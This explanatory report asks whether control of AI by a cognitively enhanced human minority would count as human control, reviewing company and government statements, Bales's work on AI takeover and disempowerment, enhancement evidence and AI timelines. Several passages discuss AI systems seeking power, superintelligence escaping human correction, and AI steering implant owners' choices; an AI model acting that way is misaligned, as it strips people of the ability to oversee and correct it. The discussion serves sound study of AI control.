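# Does Control of AI by a Cognitively Enhanced Minority Count as Human Control?

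## What does it mean for humans to control AI?

Humans control artificial intelligence when people, not AI systems, decide how advanced AI changes the world. Many researchers, companies and governments treat this as a minimum requirement for a good transition to advanced AI. We call this requirement the human-control test. Its proponents worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task, because people might be unable to correct or stop such a system if it pursued its own aims.

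Whether AI is under human control depends on which humans the test refers to. Suppose a few thousand people direct the world's most capable AI systems. They were all born human, but they have used genes, drugs or implants to raise their mental abilities enough to follow what the systems are doing, which almost nobody else can. No AI has seized power, but the other eight billion people have no more say over the future than if one had. People who want human control mainly because they fear machines may think this world passes the test, while people who want it in order to have a say may think it clearly fails. The two groups may not have noticed that they disagreed until they considered a case like this.

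### The standard in current use

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of the AI company OpenAI, made the test company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* opens with their core belief that AI should empower humans and keep people in control. They take this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They propose that AI laboratories should agree on such limits and revise them over time, and that a laboratory should have to show that its safeguards suffice before it passes each new threshold.

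*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's reason for setting limits on AI relative to people, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims match those of its makers, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, control depends on comprehension, so limits should apply to the gap between human and AI minds. Holding AI back would narrow that gap, and so would raising human capabilities. Altman allows for both in a statement on X, reproduced in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), where he adds that the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow".

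Altman may well have meant the capabilities of ordinary people with better tools. In *Our principles*, Altman (April 2026) promises that AI will give people more capability and agency, and proposes putting it in as many hands as possible. Whose capabilities he meant hardly matters if everyone's abilities grow together, but it matters a great deal if only some people's do, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

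As a purely hypothetical example, a treatment might add 30 points to a person's IQ, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a few hundred people take it, the average for eight billion people does not change, but the top of the range may rise by as much as 30 points. If a tenth of the population takes it, and the takers come evenly from the whole range, the average rises by 3 points and the median by about 2. A limit on AI that followed the ablest people could therefore loosen ten times as far as one that followed the average. The untreated nine-tenths of the population would then face much stronger AI with no increase in their own abilities.

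Another possible test of control is whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants to base the first threshold on this test. Under that rule, the abilities that count are those of the monitors. A laboratory that hired cognitively enhanced people as monitors could make its systems as advanced as those people could follow, and everyone else would have to trust what the monitors reported. The comprehension gap is the difference between what enhanced people can understand and what everyone else can check.

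Constantin says that Altman and Brockman do not specify what the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories comply, or what would happen to one that did not. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick, but perplexity measures models and does not help in choosing the people to compare them with. In a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the whole proposal as a fancy way of admitting that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the safeguards turn out to be binding, but it is fair in one respect, because a limit that changes with human ability is undefined until someone decides whose ability counts.

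Governments use the standard too. On the day of OpenAI's post, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. The first of its four guardrails for an international agreement is that AI does what "we" want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This position goes further towards specifying which humans should have control, but it assumes that "we" can tell when AI is going wrong, which a wide comprehension gap would put in doubt.

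Altman has discussed elsewhere which humans should have control. In *Our principles*, he prefers a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a handful of companies hold it through superintelligence, and he wants key decisions about AI to go through democratic processes and egalitarian principles. In an August interview, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he warned that a few companies or people might end up in control of AI with nobody else having any say. In another account of its approach, OpenAI makes two separate commitments: that powerful systems remain subject to human control, and that power not gather in the hands of a few companies, governments or individuals. The second would add little if "human control" already meant control by everyone, or on everyone's behalf, but companies repeat themselves,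 so the wording is only weak evidence that it means something else.

### What enhancement is

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's cognitive abilities, such as memory, attention or reasoning, well above what they would otherwise have been. It can be genetic, pharmacological or neural. Genetic enhancement includes direct gene editing and embryo selection, in which parents using IVF choose which embryo to implant by its genetic score for a trait. Pharmacological enhancement uses drugs. Neural enhancement works on the brain itself, for instance through a brain-computer interface, a device that lets a computer read from or write to the brain.

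Enhancement is measured against what the same person could otherwise have done. A born genius is therefore not enhanced, but a person of modest natural ability is if an implant has raised their ability far above that level. School, notebooks and a chatbot on a phone do not count as enhancement, although they add a lot to what people can do. Some authors call unenhanced people "baseline humans".

The routes to enhancement differ in ways that affect control. People can't give up the genes they were born with, and they may pass them on to their children. The effects of a drug wear off. An implant has a manufacturer and may need software updates.

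### Power over people and power to do things

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, considers whether humans must lose power when AI systems gain it. We can also ask whether anyone loses when somebody else's mind improves. The answer depends on which kind of power is meant. Power over a person is, roughly, the ability to get that person to do what they would not otherwise do. When it is illegitimate, the person under it always loses. Power to achieve things is the capacity to carry out a wide range of actions, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients, who are now healthy.

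Bales uses the distinction between power over others and power to get things done to reject an argument that humans will lose power to AI. The argument is that power for one party means less power for another, and AI systems will acquire power, so humans will lose it. The first premise holds for illegitimate power over others. But AI systems would have most reason to seek power to get things done, because it serves almost any goal. The argument is therefore invalid, because it uses "power" in two different senses.

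An argument against enhancement can make the same mistake. A better mind mainly gives a person more power to achieve things. One person can gain thirty IQ points without anyone else losing any, and may then discover something that benefits others.

The neighbour can still do harm. Bales describes several ways in which one party's capabilities can lead to another's disempowerment, and they apply easily to people as well as machines. The capable party may collect scarce resources, such as land, money or factories, and so leave less for others. It may use its abilities to gain power over others, whether to direct their labour or to stop them from interfering. Or it may remake the world to suit itself, leaving everyone else to live with the result. None of this requires malice. If enhanced people bought most of the world's computing hardware because they could make the best use of it, unenhanced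 people would have lost something even if every sale was fair.

Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' good. Bales keeps the word "domination" for illegitimate power over others, and suggests that one sign of illegitimacy is that the holder could use the power in ways that go against or ignore the interests of the people under it. If someone happens to benefit from power that another person holds for selfish reasons, Bales still counts that as domination, and one must weigh its harm against the benefit.

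Bales mostly discusses domination that somebody actively exercises. From here on, this report uses the word in the philosopher Philip Pettit's stricter sense, which is more useful for relations between enhanced and unenhanced people. A person is dominated in this sense if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. The usual example is a slave who is never harmed because the owner is kind, but who still lives at the owner's mercy.

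Besides domination, Bales names two other forms of disempowerment. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives for themselves, which includes being able to find food and shelter, form friendships and do things they find worthwhile. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales counts every sort of human influence, even the whims of a single dictator, so a world under one human dictator is not disenfranchised in this sense, and neither is a world run by a few thousand enhanced people. The other inhabitants of that second world might have plenty to eat and much to enjoy, so they need not be incapacitated, but they would still be dominated.

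Bales's paper is about takeover by AI systems. It sets aside at the outset the danger that a group of humans might use AI to disempower all other humans, so none of this is a defence of dictators. Counting by species makes sense in a contest between humanity and machines, but when some humans gain power over the rest, it overlooks the people who lose power.

### Four requirements

Control of AI by an enhanced minority might fall short of human control in several ways, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't specify which. Dividing the test into four requirements makes it easier to apply.

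1. Human controllers: those in control are human.
2. Effective control: what they decide determines what AI systems do.
3. Attribution: their control counts as humanity's, and not merely as their own.
4. Contestability: people outside the controlling group can challenge it and take control back.

Any of these can fail while the rest hold. If the world's voters elected a panel of AI systems and kept the right to dismiss it, the panel would have a mandate and would answer to people, but the controllers would be machines. A human president who is elected and removable still lacks effective control if he signs every order an AI system drafts because no adviser can follow the drafts. If a general's troops occupied the data centres, the machines might obey him perfectly and crowds might still be strong enough to drive the troops out, but nobody would call his decisions humanity's own. If everyone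 on Earth elected a council for all time, attribution would look sound on the first day, but there would be no contestability after that.

Attribution is the least familiar of the four. People readily say that France has decided something, because France has a constitution, elections and courts that turn the acts of some people into the acts of the country. Humanity has no such institutions. Something else would have to make some people's acts count as humanity's, perhaps consent, a treaty, or faithful service to everybody's interests, and these would not all give the same answer.

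The requirements can also conflict, for example when some people are enhanced. Suppose unenhanced people cannot follow a superintelligence well enough to direct it, so their control is nominal, like the president's. Enhanced people might follow it well enough to direct it, which would make control more effective. But the more they understand that others do not, the less others can check what they do, and the harder their control is to contest. Much of the disagreement about enhanced controllers is about how much contestability is lost as control becomes more effective, and whether institutions can reduce that loss.

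### Three standards

People who agree that humans must stay in control may have quite different amounts of this list in mind.

The weak standard requires only that some humans, however few, have effective control of AI. Even a lone dictator would meet it. The standard has a serious rationale, because anyone who expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everybody has good reason to want some human in control before arguing about who it should be.

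The representative standard adds attribution and contestability. Those in control must answer to humanity as a whole, and humanity must be able to replace them. Burnham's elected governments come close to meeting this standard, but a British government answers to British voters, who make up less than one per cent of humanity.

The equal-share standard goes further and requires that every person have an equal say over those in control. Altman's mention of egalitarian principles suggests a similar view but doesn't commit OpenAI to anything so exact. No world institution comes close to meeting this standard today, for reasons unrelated to enhancement. In the United Nations General Assembly, for example, India, with some 1.4 billion people, has the same single vote as Tuvalu, with about ten thousand.

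Any arrangement that meets the equal-share standard also meets the representative standard, and any that meets the representative standard also meets the weak one. An arrangement can therefore meet a weaker standard but fail a stricter one. A small number of people at a few companies already make many of the decisions that shape advanced AI. If control by an enhanced minority fails a demanding standard, current arrangements may fail it too, and it may be more useful to compare such control with them than with an ideal.

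### Three cases

Whether this counts as human control depends largely on who the enhanced people are and how they came to be in charge. Three hypothetical cases, with round numbers, cover much of the range of possibilities.

| Case | The enhanced people | Share of eight billion | How they come to control AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commissioned team | 300 genetically enhanced researchers | 1 in 27 million | The public charges them with making superintelligence safe |
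| The voluntary class | 800 million people who chose enhancement, and later their descendants | 1 in 10 | Enhancement is open to all, and over generations those who take it up come to run AI |
| The implant owners | 3,000 people with private implants linked to AI systems | 1 in 2.7 million | They come to steer the systems that their implants connect them to |

The commissioned team is the most favorable case for human control. It is also the closest to an actual proposal, since members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, have argued for enhancing researchers to do such work. The team's public mandate helps with attribution, but contestability is a problem. Suppose the team announces that a system is safe to switch on, and a parliament has doubts. The parliament can hire critics, but unenhanced critics may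 not be able to follow the team's reasoning. It can dismiss the team, but then it must either give the work to less capable people or appoint another enhanced team whose claims it can check no better. The parliament would keep the formal right to take back control, but it might not be able to judge well when to use it.

With the voluntary class, the difficulty shifts to whether its control can be attributed to humanity. The class has eight hundred million members, more than the population of Europe, so it is too large to call a clique. Nobody shut the others out, and the class may have won its position fairly, one appointment at a time. Its members could say that humanity had an open choice and this was the result. But people who decline a drug have not thereby agreed to be governed by those who take it. The members' reply is weaker still after seventy-five years, when hardly anyone of working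 age took part in the original choice and most unenhanced people are unenhanced because of what their parents or grandparents decided. If the class has used the genetic route and the changes add up over generations, some will begin to doubt that the controllers are human in the relevant sense.

The implant owners do badly on both attribution and contestability. Nobody appointed them, their implants are private, and there are only 3,000 of them. In those respects they resemble any small group that has seized power, but their implants also raise a distinctive problem for effective control. An owner's implant exchanges signals with an AI system all day, and the system may help determine which options come to mind and which of them feel attractive. Bales notes, following the political theorist Steven Lukes, that one way to exercise power over people is to shape what they want and believe, and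 that AI systems might influence civilisation indirectly by doing this to humans. A link into the brain would let them do it unusually directly. If an owner's decisions mostly originate in the AI system, the owner is only announcing decisions the system has made, and the implant owners would not meet even the weak standard.

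## How large an advantage could enhancement give, and how soon?

All three cases assume that enhancement puts some people far ahead of everyone else. No drug, genetic test or implant in use today comes close. A much stronger genetic method may be possible, but it would work on embryos, and advanced AI will probably arrive before the resulting children grow up.

Natural ability already varies widely. If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in a million would score 171 or higher, although no test measures reliably that far up. The roughly 8,000 such people alive today do not form a ruling class. Small gains wouldn't create one either, because a treatment that added five points to people across the ordinary range would leave nearly all of them within it. For enhanced people to be the only ones who can follow what advanced AI systems are doing, they would probably need gains of tens of points,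 or smaller gains on top of very high natural ability.

### Drugs

Healthy people who want to think better mostly turn to stimulants. The best studied are modafinil, which doctors prescribe for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (Ritalin), which they prescribe for attention deficit disorder. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took a single dose of modafinil, methylphenidate or d-amphetamine and then did cognitive tests. They reported each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the average score on the drug minus the average on placebo, divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

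Modafinil's overall effect was 0.12 and methylphenidate's was 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. If these effects carried over in full to an IQ test, which nobody has shown, modafinil would add about 2 points and methylphenidate about 3. Methylphenidate would then move an average person to the 58th percentile. Some skills improved more. Methylphenidate's effect was 0.43 on recall and 0.42 on sustained attention, and modafinil's was 0.28 on updating, which is replacing old items in memory with new ones.

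Weak doses do not explain the small effects, because Roberts and colleagues used the highest dose where a study tried several, and the test closest to the drug's peak in the blood where a study tested people several times. But they could not get the data they needed from more than twenty other studies, and the effect of a single dose in a laboratory is little evidence of what months of use would do. Estimates also vary between reviews. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an older analysis that put one benefit of methylphenidate as high as 1.4, but still concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020), a later trial in healthy men, found small effects of methylphenidate and no significant effect of modafinil.

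Average effects also hide differences between people. *The effect of fampridine on working memory*, a trial of a different drug, reviews earlier experiments on stimulants and working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. In healthy adults, methylphenidate improved working memory less the better it was initially. Dextroamphetamine improved it only in people whose initial working memory was low, and worsened it in those whose initial working memory was high.

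*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern on a task closer to real work. Forty people aged 18 to 35 tried to fill an imaginary knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. Simple rules of thumb, such as packing the items with the most value per kilogram first, fail on the harder versions. On four visits at least a week apart, each person took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo without knowing which.

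The volunteers found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But on the drugs they tried harder and achieved less per move. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and settled on slightly less valuable knapsacks. People who were above average on placebo tended to be below average on each of the drugs, and vice versa. Bowman and colleagues attributed this to more haphazard searching, since the first full knapsack that people put together on the drugs had less in common with the best one.

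One experiment with forty people and single doses isn't conclusive, but its findings are consistent with the working-memory results. A government that recruited 300 brilliant researchers and gave them stimulants would be treating the people the drugs seem least likely to help.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method parents can already use. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and lets the embryos grow for five or six days. It then takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ.

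A short formula gives the average benefit of implanting the embryo with the highest score, compared with choosing one at random:

expected gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos, and i(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The 15 converts the result into IQ points. R² is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the score explains. The formula halves R² because only about half of the population's variation in such a score occurs between full siblings.

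With ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54. If the score explains a tenth of the variation in IQ, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.224, or about 5 points. Repeating the calculation with other values shows the limits on the gain.

| Share of IQ variation explained | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 20% | 5.5 points | 7.3 points | 11.9 points |

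Each extra embryo adds less to the gain. Going from 10 to 100 embryos increases the gain by about 60 per cent, and one round of treatment rarely yields close to 100 eggs. Better scores help more, but doubling the gain takes a score that explains four times as much of the variance.

The main dispute is over the value of R², because a score usually predicts less well among siblings than among strangers, and parents choosing between embryos are choosing between siblings. Parents provide both genes and a home, and the two are correlated. Suppose a variant is common among families that happen to live near good schools. It will predict exam results across the population even if it has no effect on the brain. But it won't predict which of two brothers does better, because they share the same home and schools.

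Too few people had both taken an intelligence test and had their DNA read, so researchers built many early scores from data on years of schooling, which made this problem worse. Emily Merchant, a historian of science, argues in an article from UC Davis that such scores partly reflected childhood wealth and other features of people's surroundings. Scores for disease have the same weakness. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, notes that they work less well among relatives and finds that differences between embryos are usually modest.

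Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that selecting embryos with the polygenic scores then available would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average, with wide uncertainty for any one child. They also tested the method on height, which the scores predict much better, in 28 large families whose children were already grown. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families and was shorter than the family average in five.

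Companies now make more hopeful claims to parents. Polyakov (2026), in *Want a tall, smart child?*, describes firms that offer to predict which embryo will become the smartest child, and judges the benefits likely to be minimal. The companies do have better evidence than they had in 2019. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), from the screening company Herasight, tests a new score on two separate groups of siblings and reports that its effects are directly genetic. Comparing siblings is the right way to answer the objection about homes and schools, but Herasight profits from a favourable result, so an independent replication would be very useful.

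Sceptics and enthusiasts disagree by only a few IQ points about what one round of embryo selection can do. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical paper, deliberately assumes the best score that the standard method could produce and estimates a gain of 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. *Embryo selection*, an analysis from 2016 and 2017 by a writer much keener on the idea, put the ceiling at 9 points. Full siblings differ by about 12 points on average, so parents who selected the best of ten embryos would usually gain less than the ordinary gap between their children.

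### Eggs from stem cells, and edited embryos

Stronger proposals would get around the limit on the number of embryos. The first step is to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, which can develop into other cell types. This would give hundreds or thousands of embryos from a skin or blood sample. Even with 1,000 embryos and a score that explains a tenth of the variation, the formula gives a gain of only about 11 IQ points from this step alone.

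The larger gains come from repeating the selection. A laboratory would select the best embryo, grow stem cells from it, turn those into new eggs or sperm, combine them with cells from another selected embryo, and select again. Each round reshuffles the genes and might take months, while a human generation takes decades. If every round added 5 points, six rounds would add 30, but later rounds would add less as useful variation ran out.

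Scientists have made working eggs from mouse stem cells and bred live pups from them, but they have not yet completed the process with human cells. The most persistent advocate of this route is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes genetic engineering of future children. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) lists what remains unknown, including how to keep DNA intact in cells that spend a long time in culture and what happens to a child whose score lies far outside the natural range.

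Benson-Tilsen nevertheless hopes that parents who want to will one day be able to have a child with an expected IQ of about 175. Such children would, on average, have one-in-a-million ability. The best support for this is that the relationship between scores and IQ is linear within about 30 points of the average. Commenters on the post object that nobody knows whether it stays linear much further out, where hundreds of favourable variants would occur together in combinations that no living person has. Benson-Tilsen partly agrees, and doubts that anyone could safely reach 220.

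Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, usually with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* found at least three start-ups interested in editing embryos, one of which closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Another, Bootstrap Bio, makes intelligence a key part of its pitch.

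Intelligence is hard to increase by editing because many genes affect it, each very slightly. If a typical edit raised IQ by a fifth of a point, a gain of 30 points would take 150 successful edits. In a recent study of body cells, newer editing tools left unwanted insertions or deletions in fewer than one edit in 500. At a rate of one in 500, about a quarter of embryos with 150 edits would carry at least one such error. Errors are also hard to detect, because editing often changes only some of an embryo's cells and a clinic can safely remove only a few to check.

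Law also slows the work. For about a decade, the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering any trial with edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Forecasts vary with the forecaster's interests. Undark reports that Max Berry, a biotech founder, told an audience it could be done in 12 to 24 months with good funding and a willing foreign country. Three gene-therapy societies estimated that research on the risks alone would take much more than a decade. Berry could be right about a first birth, which is much easier to achieve than a safe method for making many edits at once.

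### Implants

Today's brain-computer interfaces mostly restore abilities that illness or injury has taken away. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed below the shoulders in a diving accident, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024 and can move a cursor and play chess by intending to move. Patients of its rival Synchron, which threads electrodes into the brain through a blood vessel, also operate computers by thought. In a trial at the University of California, Davis, an implant turned the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease into text with about 97 per cent of the words correct. These implants can transform a patient's life, but a healthy person can do the same things faster by hand or voice.

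Memory comes closest to an exception. In a small experiment published in 2018, researchers worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for their treatment. They stimulated the patients' memory centres with patterns recorded when the same patients had remembered things correctly, and recall improved by about a third. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have repaired the patients' memory rather than enhanced it. No published trial appears to have raised a healthy person's reasoning above its normal level.

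Adults with implants would not need twenty years to grow up, so this route could in principle overtake the genetic one. Benson-Tilsen doubts that it will. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from the many people who already carry them, but nobody has such data on altered adult brains. Testing a new device would take perhaps a year and yield a single data point. An adult brain has lost much of a child's flexibility, and the skull and the immune system both hinder implants. Each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes may take several years of research, and a large gain may need several such increases. Benson-Tilsen favours the genetic route, but says that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to enhance adults would probably be worth joining.

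### The race with AI

The genetic route has a delay that money can't remove. One AI researcher estimates that it would take 15 to 30 years before clinics could widely offer the strong methods, at least 20 more for the children to grow up, and some further years for them to solve anything. That comes to roughly 40 to 50 years, or the late 2060s to the 2070s. The researcher also doubts that enhanced people would want what others want.

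Benson-Tilsen thinks that more money and talent could bring the technology forward, but accepts that there will be a delay. Benson-Tilsen writes in the FAQ that the genetic route is "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years, using "AGI" to mean AI that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. The argument for going ahead anyway is that AGI may take longer, in which case having enhanced people sooner could reduce the risk. Suppose that in each year before AGI arrives, it has the same chance, h, of arriving. The chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is then (1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰. Enhanced people would remove this much risk if they could save the world in year 40 instead of year 50.

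At 5 per cent a year the benefit is about 5 percentage points, and at 10 per cent it is about 1. Both are large when the danger is extinction, but they depend on the strong assumptions that AGI would be fatal if it came first and that enhanced people would reliably prevent this. Benson-Tilsen concedes in *New cause area*, a post that makes a similar case, that some of the background assumptions are questionable. The benefit also depends heavily on h, and at 35 per cent a year it shrinks to about one in 30 million.

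Some forecasters now think the next year or so is at least that risky. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work a great deal. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The group would not apply the same odds to every later year, because a few years without such an AI would suggest that something was harder than expected. Even so, its forecast implies very little chance that AGI will still not exist in the 2060s.

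METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) how long a task AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours it would take a skilled human. In March 2025 the length was about one hour. The best public systems now manage up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and METR finds that the length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double two and a half times during a pregnancy.

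These tasks mostly involve software, so Benson-Tilsen could reply that AI systems have largely absorbed skills that humans had already written down, and that coding is not the bottleneck in the most important research. That reply is weaker than it was a year ago, because METR also reports progress on tasks that are hard to score, and in 2026 AI systems settled several mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Some missing idea may still delay AGI, but a plan that needs 40 years depends on such a delay.

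Enhanced researchers would come too late without a pause of several decades in AI development. Benson-Tilsen regards a pause as a top priority and asks what people would do with the time, since an unused pause only postpones the danger. Enhancement is one possible use of that time, and without some such plan it is less clear what a pause would achieve.

AI could also come before enhancement. A commenter on *New cause area* suggests building safe AI first and using it to develop enhancement more quickly and safely. A superintelligence might well shorten biological research from decades to years, though it could not easily make children grow up faster. By the time there were enhanced people, others would already control AI or have lost control of it. If an enhanced minority then came to be in charge, it would have taken over from unenhanced people, who would have had the chance to set the terms.

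### Which of the three cases could happen

The commissioned team needs the strong genetic methods. If clinics had these by 2045, the first researchers would start work around 2065 or 2070, which would be too late to make AI safe unless its development had been halted for a long time. A government that wanted a team sooner could recruit its 300 researchers from the 8,000 people who already have one-in-a-million ability. They would not count as enhanced, but most of the difficulty of checking their work would remain.

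For the voluntary class, even modest gains matter more than the comparison with natural genius suggests, because a small shift in a group's average greatly changes how many of its members have extreme scores. Suppose a tenth of the population is enhanced, that they come evenly from the whole IQ range, and that everyone's scores would otherwise follow the same bell curve. The table shows what share of people with an IQ above 145 would then be enhanced.

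| Average gain | Enhanced share of people above 145 |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 5 points | 24% |
| 15 points | 65% |
| 30 points | 93% |

Embryo selection might soon produce a gain of 5 points, which would give the class about a quarter of the top places, and unenhanced people could still check its work easily. A gain of 15 points might be enough for the class to dominate the jobs overseeing AI, even though none of its members would be cleverer than the cleverest people alive now. With a gain of 30 points, the class would hold nearly all the top places.

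Enhancing a tenth of the population would take a long time. IVF accounted for 2.6 per cent of American births in 2023, and few of those parents selected for intelligence. If a tenth of all babies from 2045 onwards had strong enhancement, they would not make up a tenth of working-age adults until around 2110. The voluntary class is therefore the slowest of the three cases to arrive. It is plausible next century if AI has stalled by then, or if people have kept AI under control for long enough that it still matters who runs it.

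The timing of the implant-owner case is the hardest to predict. It needs only 3,000 people and doesn't require waiting for a new generation, and AI might speed up the engineering. But it needs a device that makes its owner better at steering AI than someone with a keyboard, and nobody has demonstrated one. If such a device gets most of its power from the AI it connects to, the owner's own reasoning may not have to improve at all, so this case could arrive long before the other two.

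## Are enhanced people still human in the sense that matters?

If enhancement did put some people far ahead of everyone else, and those people came to run AI, one critic might say that they had left humanity behind, so their control was no more human than a machine's. Another might accept that they were human but fear that they now ranked above everyone else, so that their interests would rightly come first. These worries are separate, because someone can be human without ranking above other people, as Einstein was, and a visiting alien might have the same rank as us without being human. The first worry is about whether the controllers are human, which is the first requirement of the human-control test, while the second affects what they would be entitled to do to other people.

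### Who belongs to humanity

At least four criteria could determine who counts as human: biological species, descent from humans, the capacities humans typically share, and mutual recognition as one community. Nearly everyone alive today meets all four, so only unusual cases show how the criteria differ.

Suppose each generation of parents uses genetic enhancement to give its children 5 extra IQ points, about what choosing among ten embryos might achieve. After twenty generations the gain is 100 points, provided that geneticists keep finding changes worth making. No step is larger than the one before, so there is no obvious place to stop. *Weak transhumanism* presents moderate enhancement as a path of this kind to radical enhancement. Or suppose a group's edits have rearranged so many chromosomes that its children with outsiders are always sterile, as mules nearly always are. In *Why is it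 possible to enhance moral status*, Agar imagines a stranger case, in which engineers give a sheep the mental powers of a human person.

Biologists commonly define a species as a set of populations that can breed with each other but not with outsiders. By that definition, people on the ladder stay human as long as those at the top can have children with those at the bottom. But neighbours may be able to interbreed even when the two ends cannot. Ensatina salamanders live in a ring around California's Central Valley. Each population breeds with the next, but the populations at the two ends rarely interbreed where they meet in the south of the state. If the ladder worked like that, its twentieth generation would be a different species from unenhanced people, even though every child had belonged to the same species as its mother.

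The separated group fails the species test, but that result seems wrong. Suppose the same chromosomal change had spread by chance through a remote valley and had no effect on anyone's mind. If someone from the valley became head of an AI laboratory, nobody would say that humans had lost control of AI. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, remarks that it would be odd to need a biologist to settle a being's moral status. It would be just as odd to need one to find out whether humans were still in control.

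Descent works better as a criterion in this case. The separated group has human ancestors, and so does everyone on the ladder. The sheep has none, so it is not human by this criterion, whatever it thinks or feels. But descent alone includes too much. Cells from Henrietta Lacks, an American who died of cancer in 1951, still divide in laboratories, and they are of purely human descent. Remote descendants who had lost the power to reason would also count as human.

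If shared capacities are what make someone human in the sense that matters, the sheep qualifies, because it can weigh reasons, make plans and answer for what it does. In the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?*, the philosopher Ron Sandler imagines chimpanzees that scientists have enhanced until they are as autonomous and rational as adult humans. He concludes that if those capacities are the basis of human rights, the chimpanzees have those rights too. Everyone on the ladder also qualifies, because enhancement adds to their capacities without removing any.

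The capacity criterion has two drawbacks. It excludes babies and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities, because they lack the capacities. That matters less here than elsewhere in ethics, since babies are not candidates to control superintelligence. More seriously, AI systems might come to have the capacities too. If being able to reason and answer for one's actions were enough to make a being human, a sufficiently capable AI would be human, and the human-control test would permit control by AI, which its supporters want to prevent.

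On the mutual recognition view, humanity is a community whose members accept that they owe each other explanations and a hearing. The sheep could join if people accepted it as a member. The ladder and the separated group could qualify or not, depending on whether enhanced people still think of everyone else as their own people or come to see them as wards or a nuisance. Recognition has more to do with good government than chromosomes do. But it can't define who is human, because slave-owners refused recognition to the people they enslaved, who were still human. If belonging depended on recognition, an enhanced class could expel everyone else from humanity by looking down on them.

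| Criterion | Ladder of small gains | Separated group | Sheep with a human mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological species | Human while the two ends can interbreed | Not human | Not human |
| Descent | Human | Human | Not human |
| Shared capacities | Human | Human | Human |
| Mutual recognition | Depends on how each side treats the other | Depends on how each side treats the other | Depends on whether people accept it |

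Descent combined with the capacities of a person seems the best of these criteria for deciding whether AI's controllers are human. Descent separates people from AI systems, which is the purpose of the first requirement, and the capacities rule out cell cultures. The sheep wouldn't count as human, but it loses nothing important, because it would still be a person with a person's claim to decent treatment. However, the combined criterion is easy to meet, and the people who meet it need not resemble anyone else or care about them.

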